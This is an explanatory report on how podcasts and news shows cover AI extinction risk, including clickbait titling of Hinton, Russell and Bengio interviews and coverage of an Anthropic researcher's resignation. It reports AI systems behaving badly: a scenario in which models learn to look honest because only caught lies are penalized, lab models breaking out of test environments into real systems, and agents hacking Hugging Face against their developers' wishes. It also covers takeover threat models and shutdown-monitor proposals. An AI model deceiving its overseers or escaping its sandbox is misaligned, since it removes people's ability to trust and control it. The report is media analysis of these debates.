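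Patel also argued in 2025 that every stage of progress was proving harder than the strongest optimists expected. Alexander replied that forecasters as a group had underestimated the pace of progress. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected arrival of AGI had moved from about 2050 to 2030 in roughly five years. So far, Alexander's view has proved more accurate.

His own forecast for 2026 was too cautious. He told Patel to expect "slightly better agents, slightly better coding," but the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude then rose from under 1% to more than 26% in six months. Kokotajlo's predictions for the end of 2025 were more accurate. He thought agents would mostly stop making basic mouse errors but would not yet be trusted to work alone for long.

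The scenario's larger claims are harder to assess. The doubling METR measured at Anthropic is close to the 2.5-fold overall speedup that Kokotajlo expected from superhuman coders in early 2027. However, the measurement covered well-scoped tasks at one company, and some of the gain came from things other than AI. The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the multiplier rising to 25-fold and then 1,000-fold, which remains untested.

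Alexander had recommended Kokotajlo because of a 2021 essay predicting what 2026 would look like, which Alexander said was almost exactly right. Kokotajlo thought this was too generous and said he had gotten "a bunch of stuff wrong." He later reviewed the essay himself for Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). An independent review would be more convincing, but few forecasters publish predictions specific enough to grade.

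The guests' forecasts have also changed. Earlier in 2026, according to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, a year later than in the scenario that had made him famous. By November he had returned to 2027. Erdil's forecast moved from 2045 or later to 2040. Karpathy's ten-year forecast is far from its end date, but his low opinion of coding agents has held up poorly.

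All this favors the guests who expected fast progress, though it does not show that an explosion will follow. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects fast progress, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

### Does Patel take the labs' assumptions for granted?

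Patel depends on the labs for information. His friends work there, and the main evidence in his November essay came from Anthropic, OpenAI, and an evaluator that Anthropic had given access. The blogger invertedpassion (2026) pointed out in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that Anthropic kept METR from publishing many of the data points and was about to sell shares to the public, so it gained from appearing to accelerate. Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write the essay, so its agreement with Kokotajlo is not independent confirmation.

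Patel has money at stake too. Google's Gemini and the Grok Bot agent from Elon Musk's company have sponsored the show, and he has disclosed investments in Mechanize and in MatX, a chip start-up whose chief executive was a guest. In his notes to a 2025 interview with two senior Google researchers, shown in the Dwarkesh Podcast's listing, Patel wrote approvingly that one of them, Noam Shazeer, "just bites every bullet," including a hundredfold rise in world GDP "soon."

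In *Where I stand on RSI*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies every worry about AI, and recalls that the dangers people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted. Most of Patel's AI guests belong to that culture or used to. Even those he invites as skeptics mostly accept that machines will eventually do nearly all human work, and argue about when and how. The podcast gives much less time to Narayanan's doubts about how much capability alone can change.

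Patel answers his critics, sometimes with research he has paid for. The researcher Cindy Wu objected that he had skipped the hardest part of building AGI, which is turning vague goals into measurements that a system cannot cheat on, and collecting the data to train on them. Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* by citing one such study, which used tens of thousands of dollars or more of computing. It compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did.

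That result seems to support Wu, but Patel argued that it does not, because the improvements came mainly from filtering data and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in any other field. However, his study used public datasets and covered only pre-training. For later stages of training, as invertedpassion describes, labs buy thousands of practice tasks from companies that hire specialists in fields such as finance to design them. AI may learn to produce these tasks too, but the study provides no evidence that it will.

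Other critics think Patel has been too skeptical of the labs. For much of 2025 and 2026 he argued that models' inability to learn on the job would limit their usefulness, and he still says a system that can solve a Millennium Prize problem cannot do the job of his video editor. Mowshowitz thought people who changed their minds after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because the labs had already been describing the same acceleration.

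Patel now objects to the labs' secrecy. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), published on December 2, he argued that the gap between the models labs use themselves and those they sell will grow, and that the public cannot understand the significance of models it never sees. Christiano had told him two weeks earlier that labs cannot yet keep their models from being stolen. Labs could give customers access to a model without giving them the file that contains it, but wider access would also give more people a chance to misuse the model.

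## Why do business and self-improvement podcasts feature extinction warnings?

Most people who play *The Diary of a CEO* want advice about work, money or health, whereas Dwarkesh Patel's audience already follows AI research. Yet the show's host, Steven Bartlett, has been giving his audience warnings about AI since at least June 2023, when Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, appeared on what Bartlett billed as an emergency episode. In 2025 Bartlett interviewed three eminent computer scientists about the danger: Geoffrey Hinton on June 16, Stuart Russell on December 4 and Yoshua Bengio on December 18. He also interviewed Roman Yampolskiy in September.

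Hinton's episode has had at least 9.2 million views on YouTube, according to a copy of the video's page from The Diary Of A CEO (2025). An unofficial fan site's entry, *Stuart Russell* (2025), gives 3.6 million for Russell's. That is close to the 3.3 million for Jensen Huang's interview with Joe Rogan, which came out one day before Russell's. Huang's audience heard that an AI takeover was extremely unlikely, while Russell's heard that 2030 might be the point of no return.

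### What Hinton said, and how the show presented it

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the kind of system behind modern AI, and won a Nobel Prize in 2024. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), he told Bartlett that others had seen 20 years earlier that AI might outgrow human control, but that he had recognized it only recently.

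He changed his mind after comparing computers with brains. A neural network stores what it learns as the strengths of the connections between its parts. Because the network is digital, a company can run many identical copies, have each read a different part of the internet, and average the changes in their connections so that every copy has what all of them learned. People cannot do this because no two brains are wired alike. They share knowledge through sentences, which carry perhaps 100 bits of information each, while the copies exchange trillions of bits a second.

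This is a good reason to expect AI to know far more than any person, but not to expect it to turn on people. Hinton said nobody knows whether it will. He compared today's systems to a tiger cub, which is a safe pet only if its owner can be sure it will never want to kill anyone when it grows up. He could think of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, and he said a lot of evolution had gone into making that possible. He wants researchers to find an equivalent for AI, because a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of people would have more ways to do it than anyone could block.

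Bartlett asked sensible questions, including why Hinton had not foreseen the problem and whether people had felt the same way about the atomic bomb. He tried repeatedly to find out which outcome Hinton expected, and said Hinton must have a bias one way or the other, "because there certainly is for me." Hinton would not choose, and said he thinks people are "toast" when he feels depressed and thinks they will find a way when he feels cheerful.

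Bartlett's team then chose for him, titling the episode "I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!" The table compares the title and description of The Diary Of A CEO's *Godfather of AI* with the conversation.

| Title or description | What Hinton said | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "We've Already Lost Control" | There is "still a chance" of making AI that won't want to take over | Contradicted |
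| "a real 20% chance" of extinction | "10 to 20%," which is "just gut" | Sharpened |
| Speaking out "got him SILENCED" | Google encouraged him to stay and work on safety, but he felt it was wrong for an employee to say things that would damage the company | Contradicted |
| "deep REGRET" for helping create AI | He is sad but not "particularly guilty," since nobody expected such fast progress | Sharpened |
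| He left Google to warn people | He left mainly to retire at 75, and timed it so that he could speak freely at a conference | Sharpened |
| AI could improve health care and education | It will be "wonderful" in both | Kept |

Hinton reached his estimate of 10 to 20% by rejecting two views he finds extreme. LeCun thinks people will always stay in control, and Eliezer Yudkowsky is confident that superintelligence would kill everyone. Hinton said he did not know where between them to put the probability. The producers dropped the lower number and added the word "real," which made his estimate look measured when it was based on a feeling.

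This weakens his argument only slightly, because a 10% chance of extinction would also justify a huge research effort. The title weakens it more, because Hinton asked listeners to press their governments to make AI companies work on safety, which would have little point if people had already lost control.

Hinton himself was pessimistic. He doubted that anyone would slow AI down, said that making it safe "might be hopeless," and warned that people could be near the end unless they acted soon. But the title leaves out that last condition.

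### Russell's deadline and Bengio's hope

Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. He compares people to gorillas, whose survival now depends on what a more intelligent species decides. The full title of his episode of The Diary Of A CEO, *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), also includes two alarming claims, "2030 Might Be The Point Of No Return!" and "We've Been Lied To About AI!"

The 2030 date seems to have come from people other than Russell. According to a machine-written analysis in Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, he discussed chief executives' forecasts that AGI will arrive between 2026 and 2030, but he expects it to take longer because computing power alone will not be enough. A podcast directory's summary of *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* says he warned of extinction-level risk within 5 to 10 years, so 2030 is the earliest date in that range. The producers kept the word "might,"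 but the fan site lists the episode as "2030 Is The Point Of No Return!"

According to the same summary, AI executives privately admit to a 25 to 30% risk of extinction, which may be the basis for "We've Been Lied To." If so, the phrase is unfair to some of them. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a public statement in 2023 that AI poses a risk of extinction, and a few months before Russell's interview, Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly put the chance of things going very badly at 25%.

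Russell also proposes a solution in his book *Human Compatible*. He wants to build AI whose only objective is to satisfy people's preferences, and which starts out uncertain about what those preferences are. If someone reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the system was about to do something people would dislike, so allowing the shutdown would serve its objective. Critics reply that this reason gets weaker as the system becomes more confident that it knows what people want.

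The episode's title doesn't mention this idea, though the description mentions a "radical solution." Only two chapters have titles about building AI that people can control or that acts in their interests. Together they take up about five minutes of the two-hour episode, and the longer one begins after an hour and 39 minutes.

Bengio's episode of The Diary Of A CEO, *Creator of AI* (2025), also has a deadline in its title: "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!" But Bengio believes there may be a technical solution, and in 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to look for it. He proposes an AI that makes predictions and has no goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that another AI's planned action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. The plan works only if the predictor is accurate about situations nobody has seen before and companies agree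 to use it.

In the description, the producers credit Bengio with founding LawZero and write that he explains how "we MUST build AI that won't harm people…before it's too late." They include his hope but present it as an urgent demand. Someone who saw only the title would not learn that he had any hope.

### How the show picks its titles

Bartlett says he chooses guests out of curiosity and would be finished with podcasting if he spent a month interviewing people just for the views. In a 2024 on-stage interview, published as Podcast Business Journal's *Steven Bartlett*, he said his team settles almost everything else by experiment, and he thought it tested each episode in about 400 ways before release. About 1,000 people watch each episode in advance while their laptop cameras record when they look away, and editors use the results to cut the dull parts. The company also has an "experimentation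 and failure" team, according to *DOAC's Anthony Smith on creating podcast trailers*.

Bartlett starts looking for a title during the conversation. When a guest says something interesting, he presses a trackpad under the table to save the line. His staff run these lines as Facebook advertisements and use the most successful in titles and thumbnails. In B&T's *The Diary Of A CEO Host Steven Bartlett Reveals the “1% Move”*, Bartlett says this raised the share of people who clicked on the ads from 1 or 2% to 20%. According to the newsletter Marketing Archive, the team writes 20 to 100 titles for an episode, spends a little on advertising each one, and then does the same for the thumbnail. They continue testing after release. Bartlett has also measured the effect of ending a title with an exclamation mark, which he puts at 0.2% more clicks, and the titles of the Hinton, Russell and Bengio episodes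 contain five exclamation marks in total.

This process can produce an exaggerated title even if nobody decides to exaggerate. Suppose the staff write 50 titles for an interview, and five of them overstate what the guest said. If people click most often on those five, one of them will almost always win. To prevent this, somebody would have to check the winning title against the transcript and be willing to reject it.

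YouTube's title-testing tool uses a somewhat better criterion, watch time. YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* explains that creators can compare up to three titles, and the one with the highest watch time wins. A title that disappoints viewers should do badly because they will leave, but a title can misstate a guest's opinion without disappointing anyone. People who clicked to hear that humanity had lost control got an hour and a half of Hinton discussing how AI might kill people, and they probably did not feel cheated.

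Matt Lakajev, who runs a business called Seven Figure Creators, thinks the show used to be more wholesome. He told Lee (2026), in *From credibility to clickbait*, that anyone who tests headlines long enough ends up with "World War III or porn." His example was an episode that presented Jiang Xueqin, a geopolitics commentator, as announcing World War III, though Jiang had not said that. Lakajev offered no data, but the title of Hinton's episode fits his account.

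### Career advice and extinction in one episode

Testing explains the wording better than it explains the choice of subject. AI belongs on a business podcast because it threatens listeners' jobs, and Bartlett feels that threat himself. By 2024 he had hired a team to build an AI host that might replace him. He told Hinton that he had asked an AI agent to order drinks to the studio and it had done so without further help. He also described a chief executive who had cut a workforce of just over 7,000 to 3,600 and expected to reach 3,000 by the end of the summer.

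When Bartlett quoted the saying that people will lose their jobs to a human using AI, not to AI itself, Hinton gave the example of his niece, who answers letters of complaint for a health service. A chatbot has cut the time she spends on each letter from 25 minutes to five, so she can do the work of five people. If the number of complaints stays the same, the service needs only a fifth of the staff. Hinton thinks most jobs are more like hers than like medicine, where people would want five times as much care if it cost a fifth as much.

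In Hinton's example, the niece's job would still exist after four of her colleagues had lost theirs. The other half of Bengio's title, "These Jobs Won't Exist in 24 Months!", describes a more extreme change, and people will be able to check it in December 2027.

Hinton advised listeners to train as plumbers, since AI will take a long time to match people at physical work. He also said he has spread his family's money across three Canadian banks in case a cyberattack destroys one of them. Bartlett's listeners come for this kind of advice. But Hinton told them they could do little about extinction except put pressure on their governments. Self-improvement shows depend on the idea that people can fix their problems by changing their own behavior, and that works much better for unemployment than for superintelligence.

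Self-improvement advice and extinction warnings alternate quickly. In Russell's episode, a chapter of advice for young people lasts a little over two minutes. The next chapter, on how AI might make humans extinct, is shorter, and then the conversation turns to what people will do if nobody has to work. The episode's sponsors included Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance writing and design.

This mixture probably brings the argument about extinction to people who would never choose an episode on alignment. Hinton had a version of it for a business audience, about a dim chief executive with a brilliant assistant. In the good scenario, she makes all his ideas work and he never notices that he isn't really in control, while in the bad one, she wonders why the company needs him.

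Hinton called large job losses "definitely more probable than not" but described himself as agnostic about an AI takeover. An AI can replace a clerk without having its own goals or escaping human control, so listeners who see the job forecasts come true should not take that as evidence for the extinction forecast.

Bartlett gave Hinton another reason for covering AI so often. A billionaire friend had told him that the head of one of the biggest AI companies privately expects a dystopia in which nobody works, and does not care about the harm. Bartlett had since watched this man's interviews and decided he was lying to the public. Bartlett did not name either man, so listeners cannot check the story.

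### The BBC's investigation of the health episodes

Before Russell's interview, Bartlett released an episode about a doctor "Banned For Speaking Out" with "We've Been Lied To About Medication!" in its title. The BBC showed the episode's thumbnail in a December 2024 investigation, *Steven Bartlett sharing harmful health misinformation in Diary of CEO podcast*.

BBC reporters looked at the 23 health episodes released between April and November that year and checked the 15 that contained potentially harmful claims, with help from four medical experts. They found an average of 14 harmful claims per episode in those 15, which they had selected because the episodes seemed likely to be harmful. One such claim was that a ketogenic diet could treat cancer in place of proven treatments. Bartlett challenged his guests little or not at all. The BBC also reported that the show's monthly YouTube views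 had risen from 9 million to 15 million since it turned toward health, and that Bartlett expected to make £20 million that year, mostly from advertising.

Flight Studio, Bartlett's production company, replied that it researches guests thoroughly and offers them "freedom of expression." It said the BBC had examined a "limited proportion" of nearly 400 guests and used them to create a "broader, partial narrative," The London Economic reported. This is a fair point about the show as a whole, but it does not make the medical claims true.

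The investigation gives no reason to disbelieve Hinton, Russell or Bengio. All three are leading experts on the subject they discussed, though other experts, such as LeCun, disagree with them. Doctors can refute a false claim about cancer treatment with decades of survival data, but there is no comparable data on superintelligence.

Bartlett defended airing an opponent of Covid vaccines by saying that "the truth is usually somewhere in the middle." That is a poor rule when the data support one side. It is more reasonable for AI existential risk, where specialists disagree, although the midpoint between their guesses is still a guess. Hinton reasoned in much the same way to reach his estimate of 10 to 20%.

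Bartlett also lets experts speak outside their field. Hinton told him that companies are legally required to maximize profits, which many corporate lawyers dispute, and Bartlett replied that people could hardly blame the companies in that case. Hinton also said he suspected that Elon Musk had wanted US government data partly to corrupt elections, though he admitted he had "no reason other than common sense" to think so. Bartlett asked how this would work, but not whether there was any evidence. British broadcasting rules on accuracy and impartiality do not cover podcasts, so it is up to the host to challenge such claims.

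The similar packaging is a problem for the scientists. The producers described a Nobel laureate as "SILENCED" and a doctor as "banned," and used the same phrase about lying for episodes on medication and on AI. A listener who has learned to distrust the health episodes cannot tell from the titles that the AI guests are any different.

### Is it only Bartlett?

Chris Williamson's *Modern Wisdom* covers fitness, dating, psychology and productivity, and its audience resembles Bartlett's. Williamson interviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2024 and titled the episode with a question about whether AI will bring utopia or disaster. In October 2025 he interviewed Yudkowsky and called the episode "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All."

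Bartlett is therefore not the only host interested in extinction. Williamson's title for his Yudkowsky episode is as frightening as any of Bartlett's, but it accurately states what Yudkowsky believes and is nearly the same as the title of the book he had just published. Two episodes are too few to show that Williamson is generally more careful, but they suggest that the appeal of frightening titles may also affect which guests hosts choose. A host who wants an alarming title has a reason to prefer Yudkowsky to someone as unsure as Hinton, because a guest who is certain of disaster makes exaggeration unnecessary.

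## What do podcasts made by newspapers and public radio do differently?

Journalists at a newspaper or public broadcaster work under published standards, which cover corrections and the disclosure of financial interests and relationships. The credits of *The Ezra Klein Show* and *Hard Fork*, two podcasts from the *New York Times*, also name fact-checkers. Steven Bartlett employs researchers and editors, but they answer only to his company.

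Fact-checking helps less with AI existential risk than with most subjects. Koçak and colleagues found that disagreements about it among Lex Fridman's guests are mainly over causes and forecasts. A fact-checker can confirm that a model deceived its testers, but can't confirm a prediction that a superintelligence will deceive everyone in 2028.

News organizations' podcasts also lack some advantages of independent shows. Their interviews are usually shorter, and NPR's daily podcast *Consider This* covers a whole news story in about 15 minutes. Editing leaves less room for a host to keep pursuing a subject, as Joe Rogan did with Jensen Huang. Some listeners will never hear these shows. Pew found in 2025 that Democrats trust the *Times* and NPR far more than Republicans do, and the *Times* reserves most older episodes for subscribers.

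### Klein asks what the government has prepared

In March 2025, Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist who writes mainly about politics and policy, interviewed Ben Buchanan, the Biden White House's former special adviser on AI. In the episode, titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming," Klein said people from AI labs and from government kept telling him that AGI was close.

He largely accepted that forecast and asked what officials had done about it. His hardest question was what policy the government had for office employees if it expected AI to do much of their work within a few years. Buchanan could describe early discussions but no worked-out plan. A lab executive might have replied that this was the government's responsibility, but Buchanan could not give that answer because he had been in the government.

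Klein also asked about the conflict between safety and speed. A month earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI race. Buchanan answered that better brakes and signals had made railroads safer and also let trains run faster. Like Yann LeCun's comparison with jet engines, this analogy assumes that an industry can survive its early crashes and learn from them.

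Klein interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2025, a month after Yudkowsky's book came out. Klein had trouble accepting the step from an AI whose goals are somewhat wrong to one that kills everybody. Yudkowsky relied on arguments about evolution and AI indifference, much as he had on *Bankless*. He also wanted governments to keep AI chips in supervised data centers so that they could shut down AI development if they chose to.

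### Douthat asks who will supply the land

In May 2025, Ross Douthat, a conservative *Times* columnist, interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about the *AI 2027* scenario on his podcast, *Interesting Times*. The *Times* headlined the transcript "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination," although Kokotajlo said early in the conversation that he now expected 2028. Newspaper editors, too, can evidently choose a headline more dramatic than the interview.

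Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, was most skeptical about the timeline. He was willing to suppose that a superintelligence could design a factory to build robot plumbers, but said the factory would still need land and supply chains, which people control. He had written about zoning, and guessed that mass production would come five to ten years after the design.

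Kokotajlo expected it to go substantially faster. He imagined AIs telling a president that they could transform the economy in one year without red tape or in ten years with it, while China pressed ahead. The government would then set up special economic zones without those rules.

This makes the forecast depend on politics as much as engineering, and American politics has since moved in Douthat's direction. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to a tally cited in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new data centers. But neither governor had a superintelligence promising enormous wealth within a year, so Kokotajlo could still be right about what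 a president would do.

Douthat also asked where an AI would get goals that nobody gave it. Kokotajlo compared the AI to a call center worker who seems to want to solve the caller's problem, but who may be paid in a way that makes protecting themselves more important. In the scenario, developers grade AIs on how impressive their research is and add some training in honesty. Since developers can penalize only the lies they catch, the AIs learn to appear honest.

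Douthat's interview lasted 59 minutes, according to the episode listing, about a third as long as Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander a month before. Patel used the extra time to question the numbers behind the intelligence explosion. Douthat skipped most of those numbers, but a listener who knows nothing about AI research could follow his objection and judge the reply.

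Less than a week later, the *Times* released Douthat's interview with Vance, which they had recorded in Rome. Vance said he was worried about AI and had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the US government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

The vice president's answer was striking because his administration was encouraging the labs to move quickly. Many podcast guests have argued that competition will keep anyone from stopping, and Vance, one of the few people who might have to decide whether to stop, could not say they were wrong.

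### *Hard Fork* and the lawsuit

Kevin Roose, then a *Times* columnist, and Casey Newton, who founded the technology newsletter Platformer, hosted *Hard Fork* from 2022 until August 2026. It was the most informal of the three shows. Fridman had interviewed Yudkowsky for more than three hours, but when Yudkowsky appeared on *Hard Fork* in September 2025, just before his book came out, he shared the episode with a discussion of whether the iPhone was past its peak.

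The hosts also interviewed lab leaders, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, as Roush (2026) notes in *Roose, Newton sign with talent agency*. Altman joined them for a live show in San Francisco in June 2025. The *Times* had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and that case led to the order to preserve users' chats. Almost as soon as he came on stage, Altman asked whether they were going to talk about the *Times* suing his company because the paper did not like user privacy. Roose and Newton said they had no part in the lawsuit.

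Altman had a real complaint about privacy, but he also put his interviewers on the defensive before they had asked him anything difficult. He could not do that to Theo Von when they discussed the privacy of chats a month later, because an independent host does not have this conflict.

The hosts still asked about people whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged. Altman said OpenAI tried to cut such conversations off or suggest professional help, but admitted that the company had not worked out how to get a warning through to someone close to a psychotic break. His answer was more informative than a p(doom) estimate would have been, because he was describing a failure in a product that hundreds of millions of people were using.

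Newton also had a conflict of interest, because his fiancé works at Anthropic. Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI* opens with this disclosure and links to a longer ethics statement. On *Hard Fork*, he and Roose regularly mentioned both the relationship and the lawsuit. Listeners therefore knew that one host had a reason to favor Anthropic and that both worked with a company that was suing Anthropic's main rival, but they had to judge for themselves whether either fact affected the questions.

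### How Jacob Coxon's resignation became a mass news story

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and were "gambling with our lives." He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade."

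The Anthropic researcher was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake.

His former colleagues then agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another safety lead there, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*,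 2026).

Companies usually dispute such a resignation or say nothing. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation. The replies also made the story easier to report, because a journalist no longer had to rely on one former employee.

The first post had 169 million views a week later, as a copy in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026) shows. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril," got about 1 million in two days.

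Lichtenberg thinks the difference was mostly timing, since more senior people had already made much the same argument. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to support ways of deliberately pacing development. The public had also turned against data centers. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% of respondents worried that data centers would raise electricity prices.

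This explanation is plausible but hard to test with a single case. Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering one, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right. Lichtenberg overlooks this when he treats the views as more than 100 million accounts showing that the public is open to the idea. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, whether or not they agree with it, and can count the same person more than once.

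Coxon began giving interviews the same day. He told CBS News that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'" (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, 2026). The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell," and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

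### What reporters found out

*Scoop* (2026), an interview with Axios, gave several facts that the viral post lacked. Coxon had spent only four months of his three years in the industry at Anthropic. He left two months before he would have received any equity, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation of the company, but he still owned equity in OpenAI.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president on AI, makes a common accusation that companies like Anthropic exaggerate the danger to raise money and win rules that suit them. Amrith Ramkumar, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, pointed out on the *PBS News Hour* that Coxon had quit and so did not necessarily have anything to gain, according to a transcript from the public television station TPT. But if frightening people does raise valuations, Coxon could still profit from his OpenAI equity, although accusing OpenAI of recklessness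 would be an odd way to raise its valuation.

Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but was worried that pressure to race would make it cut corners in the future. He had written on X that neither company "is acting responsibly." The two statements are compatible if he thinks racing is irresponsible in itself. But many readers of the post would have assumed he had seen specific misconduct, and it took a reporter's questions to show that he had not, at least at Anthropic.

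Reporters could also correct Coxon's critics. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied to Coxon that he was surprised anyone could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job," but Coxon's time at Anthropic alone had been four months.

Axios also made a mistake when its editors wrote that nobody was describing an imminent high-level threat. The same article quoted Marks as saying that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. The editors did sensibly warn readers that the researchers' claims were "impossible to validate or appraise."

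### How public radio covered it

NPR covered the resignation the next day in a conversation of about five minutes. The host, Sacha Pfeiffer, interviewed NPR reporter Huo Jingnan rather than Coxon. According to the transcript of Pfeiffer and Huo's *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Pfeiffer said it was hard to know how seriously to take the warning and asked how such a thing could happen.

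Huo outlined how AI that improves AI could escape human control and wipe people out, but added that "we're not there yet." As evidence that the worry was not purely theoretical, Huo described how OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face that summer. Transcripts of the incident showed that the agents understood people did not want them to do this.

The segment was clear and efficient, and it covered most of the argument that AI is dangerous. But Kokotajlo was the only outside speaker, and nobody argued that progress from current methods might level off or that engineers might fix problems as they appear. Three-hour interviews with one guest often have the same gap, but it is harder to excuse on a news program, which could have played a half-minute clip of a skeptic.

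NPR returned to the subject on September 15 with Brumfiel's *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (2026), an explainer on whether and how AI could wipe out humanity. Four days later, *On the Media*, a weekly program about journalism, devoted an episode to the debate over AI's dangers. The summary of the episode, WNYC Studios' *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026), called the debate "feverish." Rogan, by contrast, told a comedian that he thought "we're in trouble."

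The *Times* no longer had *Hard Fork* to cover the story. Roose and Newton had left to start their own company, as Roose explains in *Leaving The Times*, and had planned their last episode for August. On September 16, NPR (2026) announced that it would carry their new AI show, *Machine Gods*, starting in October. Roose said in the announcement that most coverage of AI was "either cheerleading or doomsaying."

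### "What are we supposed to do about it?"

Emily Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, asked this in the headline of a commentary two days after the resignation. A friend who reports on arts and culture had asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse," and she found no answer in Coxon's posts. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) points out that he proposed no law, identified no project to shut down and named no executive who should resign. He mainly urged other researchers to think about what the next few years would feel like and to demand different conditions.

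She also wanted evidence, such as emails or examples of executives ignoring a warning. Two other technology journalists agreed. Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and predicted that general fear would produce terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not a whistleblower, because he had revealed nothing new about the companies.

The lack of a proposal and the lack of evidence are separate objections. The first makes the warning less useful to the general audience Coxon had chosen to address, but no less likely to be true, since a person can notice a fire without knowing how to put it out. The second is more serious, because readers learned that a well-placed person and several of his colleagues were afraid, but not what they had seen that would justify the fear.

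Forlini did not think Coxon had done more harm than good. She gave him credit for forgoing his Anthropic shares, though she did not mention his OpenAI equity. She hoped that a resignation without documents would make it easier for others to speak. In a short NPR segment the day before, Huo had partly answered her question. When Pfeiffer asked what people like Coxon wanted, Huo said they wanted governments to make the companies slow down, perhaps through something like an arms control treaty between the United States and China.

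### Correction, challenge and disclosure

A newspaper's main advantage in correcting errors is that someone other than the host is responsible for it. A fact-checker would probably have questioned Geoffrey Hinton's claim to Bartlett about companies' legal duty to maximize profits before the episode came out. On an independent show, correction usually depends on who else is present. Patel overstated Kokotajlo's view in November 2026, and listeners heard the right version only because Kokotajlo was there to correct him.

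Published sources help listeners check what they hear. The notes to The Ezra Klein Show's 2026 interview with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, list the articles that came up and where to find a transcript. Fridman and Patel also publish transcripts, so a small team can match a newspaper in this respect. NPR warns that contractors produce its transcripts in a hurry and that the audio is the authoritative record.

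News organizations have no clear lead in challenging guests. A host's knowledge and persistence seem to matter more than who employs them. Patel knows more about AI research than Klein or Douthat and asked Kokotajlo harder technical questions, while Klein and Douthat know more about government and asked officials what they would do. Rogan has neither advantage, but he argued with Huang about an AI takeover for longer than most news programs spend on the whole subject.

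Disclosure is more consistent at news organizations, though Patel has also disclosed his investments in AI companies. *Fortune* told readers that its journalists had used generative AI for research on Lichtenberg's article. Disclosing a conflict does not remove it, however, and a show can have more than one. *Machine Gods* has a host whose fiancé works at Anthropic and a broadcaster that takes Anthropic's money. Newton tells readers about his fiancé before an interview begins. Pfeiffer mentioned that Anthropic is a financial supporter of NPR only after the conversation about Coxon had ended, so anyone who stopped listening early would have missed it.

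## What happens when a long interview is cut into short clips?

Many people see only a clip of an interview, so they never hear the disclosure at the end or the qualification a guest gave before answering. Ed Elson, co-host of the business podcast *Prof G Markets*, realized how common this was when several strangers in a row told him on the street that they loved his clips but did not listen to the show. He concluded that "clips are the content," according to Michigan Public's *The clipping economy* (2026). The livestreamer Hasan Piker averages about 33,000 views per stream and more than 700,000 per clip.

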